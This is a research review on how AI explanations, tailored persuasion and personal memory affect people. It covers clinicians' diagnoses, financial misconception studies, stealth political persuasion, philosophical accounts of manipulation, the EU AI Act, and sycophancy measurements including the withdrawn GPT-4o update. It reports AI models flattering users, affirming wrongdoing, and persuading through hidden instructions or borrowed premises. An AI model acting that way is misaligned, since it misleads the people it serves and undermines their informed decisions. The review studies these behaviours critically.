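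GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the brief answers and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list, so some of the radiologists' improvement must have come from better advice. On the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and the radiologists who saw the list scored slightly higher (95.8% against 94.0%). Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where advice makes the most difference, and that step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. The safest conclusion is that step-by-step answers from that model helped the radiologists most overall, but nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the way the reasons were presented.

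The radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful, so a hospital could not have used those ratings to tell which format improved their diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy more if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis. This seems to contradict the advice from Xu and colleagues, but early suggestions may simply have more influence, even when they are wrong. The best order therefore probably depends on how accurate the AI is.

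### Acceptance without accuracy

Other experiments measure only whether doctors accept the advice. *SHAP*, a common way to explain a prediction, gives each input a share of the credit. Suppose a model predicts that an average surgical patient will need one unit of blood, but that a particular patient will need three, because she is anaemic and her operation is long. Anaemia alone would raise the prediction from 1 to 2, and a long operation alone would raise it from 1 to 1.5. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages their effects:

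anaemia: (1 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25

long operation: (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75

The two shares add up to the two extra units. These scores describe how the model's output depends on its inputs, but a surgeon doesn't normally think in such numbers.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood for surgery, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. The advice came as a result alone, as a result with SHAP scores, or with a clinical explanation. The researchers measured acceptance by how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

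weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) ÷ (advice − first decision)

A doctor who first orders two units, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three has a score of 0.5. Senior doctors averaged 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP scores and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. Residents, who are still in training, averaged 0.51 with the result alone and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. The clinical explanation therefore had a larger effect on senior doctors, who had been more reluctant to follow the AI.

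Trust, satisfaction and ratings of usability rose along with acceptance. But the experiment didn't measure whether the doctors made better final decisions. The lay people who judged moles also accepted advice more readily when it came with reasons, including when the advice was wrong. The doctors saw the clinical explanation together with the SHAP scores, so its advantage may be partly due to the extra information.

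People may also think an explanation has better content when it just has a better format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, which removes one input at a time and records how the output changes. Members of the public and medical students felt they understood the simpler method better, and they trusted it more. But when the researchers separated text from charts, the only remaining difference was between the simpler method in text and SHAP in a chart. The participants seem to have mainly preferred text, but text was also the format that most increased automation bias among lay people in the melanoma task.

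Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied sonographers estimating fetal age from ultrasound images with an AI's help. Explanations made some of them more accurate and others less accurate. If developers could predict who would benefit, they could show explanations only to those people, but job title isn't enough to predict this, since the participants all had the same job.

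### Pitching an answer at the reader's level

To adapt to a reader's expertise, a model must work out how much she knows and write something that suits her. Models have had trouble writing suitable explanations even when told the reader's level. In *ELI-Why* (2025), Brihi Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for readers at elementary school, high school or graduate school level. People who read the answers without knowing the intended level identified it correctly 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations that lay people had collected from the web.

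Readers with different levels of education then judged whether the explanations met their own needs. They rated GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suitable than those that people had chosen. The study didn't measure what readers learned from the explanations. Newer models are probably better at this, but the experiment shows why it isn't enough to tell a model to write for a ten-year-old without checking that the result reads that way to other people.

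In an ordinary conversation, the model has to guess what the user knows. Shramay Palta and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, analysed 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and estimated the user's expertise and the level of the answers. The chatbot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of the conversations, and this was associated with a good experience for users at every level of expertise. Users seemed less satisfied when the answer was below their own level, especially on complex tasks.

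So developers who want satisfied users have a reason to avoid talking down to experts, but little reason to simplify answers for beginners. The expert answers may have been better, or beginners may enjoy answers that sound expert whether or not they can use them. These were ordinary conversations, not an experiment, so it's impossible to tell which. A developer who trained a chatbot on satisfaction alone might never find out that beginners weren't following its answers.

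### When help gets in the way

Education researchers have studied adaptation for much longer, and they usually measure what people have learned. One of their findings, the *expertise reversal effect*, is that help which benefits beginners can hinder people who already know the subject.

In a 2001 experiment, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues taught trade apprentices to program electrical relay circuits. At first, the apprentices learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems. With more training, this advantage disappeared, and eventually they learned more from solving problems.

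The usual explanation is that people can only keep a few things in mind at once. A beginner who has to solve a problem uses most of her attention searching for a method, and a worked example lets her concentrate on how the method works. An expert already has the method in long-term memory, but she can't easily ignore the example, so she uses attention comparing each step with what she knows.

A second explanation is that gaps in a text can make a knowledgeable reader think. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave students different versions of a text about heart disease. Students who knew little about the subject did best with a version that spelled out every connection. Students who knew more did better on questions that required a deeper understanding when the text left some connections out, apparently because they had to work those out themselves.

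The effect is well supported. In *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (2025), Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues combined the results of dozens of experiments. Beginners learned more with a lot of help than with a little, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while people with more knowledge learned more with less help, by about 0.4. If the aim was to teach, an AI that explained everything in full would therefore be good for beginners and bad for experts.

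The results from Xu and colleagues are somewhat similar. With text explanations, lay people scored 2.9 points higher than with a prediction alone, and physicians scored 8.1 points lower. But neither difference was statistically reliable, and the two groups did different tasks. The lay people also may not have learned anything. They were more accurate because they followed an AI that was usually right, and nobody tested them on new moles without it. In a teaching experiment, that improvement would count as a gain only if it lasted after the help was gone.

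### Why matching learning styles doesn't work as well

Many teachers believe that some pupils are visual learners and others verbal learners, and that each group learns best from teaching in its own style. The evidence for this is far weaker than the evidence for adapting to expertise. Harold Pashler and colleagues explained in 2008 that to prove the theory, researchers would have to sort pupils by style, randomly assign each pupil one kind of teaching, and give everyone the same test. Visual learners would have to do better with pictures, and verbal learners with words. If both groups did better with pictures, a school should use pictures for everyone, even if visual learners gained more. Pashler and colleagues found almost no studies that met this standard, and several good ones that contradicted the theory.

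*Is it really a neuromyth?* (Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger, 2024) combined 21 studies and found that pupils did about 0.3 standard deviations better on average when the teaching matched their style. But only about a quarter of the measures showed the pattern that Pashler and colleagues required, and many of the studies were poor. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger conclude that the benefits are too small and too rare to justify using learning styles widely in schools.

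Adapting an explanation to what a person knows gives her information she is missing, whereas adapting it to her learning style usually just follows a preference she reported on a questionnaire. Someone who doesn't know that heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid can't follow an explanation that assumes it, and someone who does know gains nothing from hearing it again. A person who prefers words can still read a map, which will probably teach her more about the shape of a coastline than a paragraph would. The best format often depends on the subject, and is then the same for everyone.

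Preferences can also mislead the people who have them. In a 2017 experiment by Abby Knoll and colleagues, students studied lists of words and pictures and predicted how much they would remember. Their learning styles were related to their predictions but not to how much they remembered. Similarly, the radiologists' ratings of the three formats had little to do with which one helped.

A preference for rules over cases, or for context over categories, could turn out to be like knowledge or like a learning style. Unlike a preference for pictures, it may affect what a person accepts as a good reason. The closest evidence comes from the 1970s, when the psychologist Gordon Pask taught students to classify imaginary Martian animals. Some students liked to learn one detail at a time, and others liked to start with an overview. Students whose materials matched their approach did far better than those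 whose materials didn't. But the groups were very small, later attempts to replicate the effect had mixed results, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with an AI's explanations. Such an experiment would give both kinds of explanation to people who prefer rules and to people who prefer cases, and check who made better decisions when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

Even a real effect is only useful if the AI can tell which users are which. Suppose half of a tutoring program's users are beginners, who learn 0.5 standard deviations more with full explanations than with brief ones, and the other half are experts, who learn 0.4 less. Full explanations for everyone would then be 0.05 better on average than brief ones for everyone. If the program guesses each person's level correctly with probability q and adapts to its guess, the average benefit over brief explanations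 is

(0.5q − 0.4(1 − q)) ÷ 2

If the program guesses correctly 90% of the time, the benefit is about 0.21. At 60%, roughly the accuracy of a chatbot that guessed people's reasoning style from their nationality, the benefit is only 0.07, barely better than giving everyone the full explanation. A few questions about the subject can reveal a lot about what someone knows, and the program can check again as they learn. Reasoning style is harder to test, and a wrong guess may be harder to notice because an explanation in an unfamiliar style can still make sense to the reader.

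## Experiments on tailored persuasion and the line to manipulation

An explanation that suits its reader may persuade her more easily, whether or not it is correct. This is useful when the AI is correcting her mistake. Ross, So and Lo (2026, *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*) tested this on mistaken beliefs about money, such as the belief that investors can reliably predict markets from past performance.

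### Talking people out of financial mistakes

Ross and colleagues ran three studies with American workers and registered their plans in advance. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that all ten were common misconceptions. Next, each person explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. Most then discussed it with a chatbot, and everyone rated it again at the end. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o playing a financial expert, and its instructions included reasoning from finance professors.

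In the first study, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants had also discussed with a chatbot. The change lasted at least ten days among those who returned for the follow-up. On average, participants ended up unsure rather than convinced of the opposite.

The third study varied how sophisticated the arguments were. Some participants got arguments at their self-reported level of financial sophistication, and others got arguments at least three levels above or below it. Matched arguments moved beliefs by about 54 points on the 200-point scale. Arguments below a person's level moved beliefs 29 points less, and arguments above it did about as well as matched ones. Participants also considered the AI less competent when it argued below their level. An AI therefore seems to lose credibility when it argues below people's level, but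 may not when it argues above it. This fits the Bing Copilot conversations, in which beginners seemed content with expert answers.

The 29-point gap is probably too large, though. Someone near the bottom of the scale can't get an argument three levels below their own, so the people who got such arguments must have been fairly sophisticated. In the first study, people with above-average sophistication changed their minds about 23 points less than those below average, and less sophisticated people found the chatbot more credible. For the same reason, the people who got arguments above their level were relatively unsophisticated, so harder arguments may have worked less well than they appear to have. Ross and colleagues' exclusion rules also shrank the groups unequally, leaving 44% of the matched group but 80% of the group with simpler arguments.

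The second study varied whether the chatbot was instructed to correct the misconception or only to discuss it. Among people whose chatbot corrected the misconception, belief fell 49 points more than among people who did an unrelated task. Among those who only discussed it, average belief hardly changed, but more people became *entrenched*, meaning they ended at least five points more convinced than they began. This happened to 10.8% of people who did the unrelated task, about 20% of those who just wrote down their reasons, and 27.6% of those who discussed the misconception with the chatbot.

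GPT-4o may have contributed to the problem. When Ross and colleagues asked it five times whether it agreed with each statement, it sometimes endorsed the misconception. A newer model might be more consistent, but the result makes it hard to argue that a chatbot does no harm by politely exploring a user's mistaken reasoning.

Little in Ross and colleagues' method depended on the chatbot being right, though they didn't try to instil a false belief. The chatbot had information about which statement the person believed and why, argued at a chosen level, and was instructed to change the person's mind. A company selling bad investments could set up a chatbot in the same way. Tailoring that helps to correct errors could therefore also help to create them, unless people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

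### How much tailoring adds

Other researchers have given AI much more personal information, and their results conflict. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match people's psychological profiles. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people found these messages more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the benefit varied by personality trait and subject, and that it persisted when people knew an AI had written the message.

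*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three ways of personalising a conversation. Researchers gave the model each person's opinion and their reasons for it, trained it on data that included personal details, or trained a second model to pick the replies most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation made the conversations slightly more persuasive, but much less so than using a larger model or training a model to persuade.

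These results may conflict partly because the tasks differ. Without tailoring, everyone sees the same advertisement, so matching it to the reader can improve it a lot. A chatbot already responds to each user's objections without any personal data, so adding a profile of the user may help little.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, and messages written for the right kind of person did better than generic ones in only one. If this holds for reasoning styles, a chatbot that guessed a user's style from her nationality, and was wrong about two times in five, could easily persuade less than one that didn't guess.

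Tailoring can also change how people feel about an AI without changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

### Persuading by volume

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found essentially no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Newer models have done better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with several kinds of human expert, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In text conversations about British policy, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and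 the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

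In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. The persuaders chose their own approaches, so this wasn't a controlled test, but it doesn't support the idea that matching someone's values is the best way to change their mind.

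Accuracy also mattered little. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). So people are poorly protected against a chatbot that argues for something false, even one that has no information about them. A patient who reads 37 claims about her mole can't check them all, and may take the number as a sign that the case is strong.

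When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. But a decision can matter for much longer than the opinion behind it. In another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

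### Persuasion that the user doesn't notice

Participants in these experiments talked to someone who was openly trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then had them use it for everyday tasks. For some voters, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

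Eight weeks of this hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Participants in another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden persuasion would shift 1% of votes, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would shift 21%.

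The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned. If the instructions had no effect on them, the average effect on the rest was about

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06

standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The comparison somewhat flatters open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while the hidden arguments had had days or weeks to fade.

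Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. This is less reassuring for advice than for politics, because a patient who asks about a mole has already raised the subject, so a biased chatbot doesn't have to wait for it to come up. In a test closer to her situation, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of about 0.10 remained three weeks later.

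### A true conclusion from a borrowed premise

Persuasion isn't wrong in itself, and philosophers disagree about when it becomes manipulation. Suppose the patient's mole is on her left cheek, and her grandmother taught her that moles on the left side, near the heart, are the dangerous ones. The AI has found two warning signs and recommends a biopsy. If asked, it would say the side makes no difference. But it tells her that she should have the mole checked because it's on her left, and she does. The advice is right, and the AI has argued for it using a belief of hers that it doesn't share.

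LibreTexts' *Persuasion Rational Argument vs. Manipulation*, a chapter for students, recommends arguing from premises that other people accept, because doing so treats them as adults who can make up their own minds. But the chapter also assumes that the speaker thinks the reasons are good.

A common view is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. On this view, the AI hasn't manipulated the patient, because she reasoned from the premise to the conclusion. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) thinks the view is too narrow. In one example, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The plan works only because the voters think about what he says, yet he still seems to manipulate them.

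Looser versions of this view do cover the patient's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one in which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The patient doesn't know that the AI rejects its own argument, so the influence is at least partly hidden. In Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator interferes with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they actually have, which includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The patient had a good reason for a biopsy, the mole's ragged border, and the AI gave her a bad one. Renzo's version seems the most useful here because it identifies what she loses. Without the good reason, she may ignore a mole with a ragged border that later appears on her right arm.

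Joel Rudinow argues that manipulation works by deception or by exploiting a supposed weakness. The AI exploits the patient's false belief about the left side of the body, so this counts as manipulation on his account too. But someone has to decide what counts as a weakness. Suppose instead that she believes God wants her to look after her body, and the AI cites this as a reason for the biopsy. She wouldn't call her faith a weakness, and a designer who did would be judging her by a norm she rejects. The same problem would arise with someone who trusts intuition more than rules. Rudinow's account therefore can't settle whose reasoning norms an AI should follow, because applying it requires choosing those norms first.

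Michael Klenk gives a third account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. He thinks that manipulators are indifferent to whether their method of influence reveals good reasons, and he rejects the popular idea that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, even sound arguments can be manipulative. In one of Gorin's examples, someone gives you two months of excellent advice purely so you will trust him enough to believe a lie later.

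On this account, whether the AI manipulated her depends on how it came to use the argument about the left side. If its training rewarded anything that got patients to the clinic, it manipulated her. That would be so even if it had cited the ragged border, a true and relevant reason, because such a system would give her a bad reason as soon as a bad reason worked better. The account also suits AI because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. A regulator can examine how developers trained a model, and a model trained only to pick the most persuasive reply is indifferent to whether its reasons are good.

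An AI can still argue from a premise it doesn't accept if it is open about it. The philosopher John Rawls called this *reasoning from conjecture*, and the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman defends it against the objection that it is insincere. The AI could tell the religious patient that, if her faith requires her to look after her body, this seems to be a reason to have the biopsy. Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept, which seems too strict for a case like this. The AI couldn't use the argument about the left side this openly, because once it admitted the side was irrelevant, it would have to give the patient another reason.

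### Whether the influence survives disclosure

This suggests testing whether the influence would still work if the user knew how the AI had achieved it. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) applies a similar "sunlight test" to a subtler case, where a persuader gives only sound arguments for something she believes but leaves out a fact she thinks would mislead the listener. For example, an AI might not mention to the patient that two warning signs is the minimum for a biopsy, because she might refuse if she knew. If she knew it was withholding such facts, she would stop treating its advice as complete, so the omission fails the test.

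Breakey makes exceptions when people expect a one-sided case, as they do from a lawyer or a salesperson. But a patient who asks for medical advice has no reason to expect one. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician, who kept quiet about a risk because of what her patient might decide.

The test also separates harmless adaptation from manipulation. A chatbot can admit that it chose simpler words because the user is new to finance without weakening its argument. In the experiment on basic income, the chatbot had hidden instructions to avoid arousing suspicion, so those instructions fail the test.

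However, some manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, whose targets usually know what is happening. A chatbot that begged a lonely user not to log off could easily pass the test.

Knowing about an influence may also do little to weaken it. Ross and colleagues cite research showing that people stay close to the first number they see, an effect called *anchoring*, even after being warned about it. A frightening story about one man's cancer might still frighten the patient after the AI admitted choosing it to frighten her. The test works better if we ask whether she would still consider what the AI told her a good reason once she knew how it had persuaded her.

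Good arguments can also fail to persuade. Someone who distrusts machines might reject sound advice only because they learned that an AI wrote it.

Finally, applying the test requires knowing how the AI persuaded the user, and the AI's own explanation may not be faithful. Developers can apply the test more reliably to things they control, such as the model's instructions, the data it has about the user and what its training rewarded.

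### What EU law prohibits

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Despite the word "purposefully", the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

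A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This list is much narrower than Rudinow's idea of a weakness, and doesn't include poor financial knowledge, a false belief about moles, or a habit of trusting stories more than statistics.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The AI that cited the left side of the patient's body got her to have a biopsy she needed, so it probably didn't break the law, even though it acted wrongly under most of the philosophical accounts. A company that secretly promoted basic income as Velez and colleagues did would clearly be using a deceptive technique, but it would be hard to show that a tiny change in opinion had caused significant harm. Tailoring alone isn't illegal either. The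 European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself.

Article 5 would also be hard to apply to the chatbot that entrenched financial misconceptions by discussing them. Bad investments can cause serious harm, but the chatbot used no obvious manipulative technique and only failed to correct a mistake. The same is true of many chatbots that agree with what a user already believes, so the only specific limits on most such conversations are the rules developers publish for their own models.

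## Measurements of sycophancy in models that know their user

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was so agreeable the company withdrew it within days, even though its published rules already discouraged sycophancy. Rules alone can't prevent sycophancy, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on what its training rewards, and training on people's approval tends to reward agreement.

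### How approval comes to reward agreement

From people's choices between pairs of answers, developers build a *reward model*, a second program that gives each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. In the standard version of this method, the best possible result multiplies the odds of giving answer A rather than B by

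e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user and people choose it 55% of the time. Its score is then about 0.2 higher. If the chatbot used to give each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot now agrees 88% of the time. A slight preference among the raters has become a strong habit in the model.

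Raters also reward accuracy, but only when they can recognise it. A rater who doesn't know whether a ragged border matters can still tell whether an answer agrees with her. Sycophancy is therefore probably hardest to train away on subjects raters know little about.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a set of people's choices between answers and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer, according to Artificial Ideas. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about agreeable chatbots, that people and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

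### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

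OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy, since people liking the answers was part of the problem. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

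OpenAI also noticed that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

### What happens when a model remembers its user

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of memory with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, asking about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

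An answer counted as *agreement sycophancy* if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, or with a summary of the student drawn from that history (a *memory profile*).

| Model | Agreement without context | Change with history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
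| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Jain and colleagues report the changes as percentages, but the figures are percentage points because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. A memory profile therefore raised Gemini's rate of agreement from 30% to roughly 75%, which is much more than a 45% relative increase.

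It's less clear that the models agreed more because they knew the user. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated conversations with no details about the student also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. When students rated how well a model understood their personality, their ratings weren't significantly related to how much it agreed. A useful further test would be to give the model another student's profile with the same instruction. If agreement rose just as much, the model would be responding to the instruction, regardless of who the user was.

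The researchers separately measured *perspective sycophancy*, which is mirroring the user's viewpoint. A model can do this without praising anyone. They asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own politics.

Having the conversation history made no significant difference on average. But the better a model had inferred a student's politics, the more its explanations matched them. Compared with no understanding, a very accurate understanding added about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

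Whether this is a fault depends on the question. "Explain one policy" has many good answers, and a model could describe a carbon tax to one student and faster permits for nuclear plants to another without misleading either. It would be a fault if the model told them different things about what a carbon tax does.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation made the models more emotionally supportive, but its effect on whether they kept an independent view depended on their role in the conversation.

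### What agreement does to users

Models also agree readily with people they know nothing about. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. When people answered open-ended requests for advice, they affirmed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models did so about 48 points more often, or nearly nine times in ten. (The paper says "48% higher", but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models ranged from 38 to 55 percentage *points* above people.)

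These rates count only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the user's action, which a typical model did in about 885 of 3,027 replies. The models also affirmed the user in 51% of cases where Reddit readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, and in 47% of cases where the user described something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who got the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

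The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot would have misled any users who had done nothing wrong.

In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a conflict where readers had judged them to be in the wrong. How right they felt and how willing they were to make amends did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or on whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Adapting the tone therefore seems fairly harmless here compared with adapting the conclusion, and just labelling advice as AI-generated probably won't protect anyone.

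Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee reports that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The third chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision.

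In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

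### Why agreeable advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning.

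Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the conversations to push people further apart. When a decision had a right answer, people also got closer to it. A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart.

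This doesn't contradict the results from Cheng and colleagues, who compared an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one. A slanted adviser can be worse than a critical one and still better than none, because it may mention facts that the user hadn't considered.

How much the slant misleads people probably depends on whether they allow for it. Suppose there are four facts for a decision and four against, and each fact in favour doubles the odds that the decision is right, while each fact against halves them. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all eight should stay there. If a chatbot mentions all four facts in favour but only one against, someone who takes these as a fair sample will multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and end up 89% sure, even though every statement she heard was true. Someone who knows that the chatbot favours her side can discount what it says, and Conlon and Schwardmann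 think many users do. The choices of people who used AI at least weekly also converged more.

Long conversations may be more dangerous. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show that even a user who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally can become confident of something outlandish. Most experiments use conversations too short to show whether this happens to real people.

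### Whether newer models agree less

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. They wrote two messages for each of their 30 tasks, one from a user leaning each way. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, and they found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. They also found that users rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much agreement as they already get, which would give companies little reason to increase or reduce it.

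However, these opening messages included no stored information about the user. A model could do well on them and still agree too much once it has a memory profile, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. GPT-5.1's results suggest that this isn't inevitable.

Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that chatbots often reject an absurd claim at first, then accept it if the user keeps insisting. One of the universities added that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

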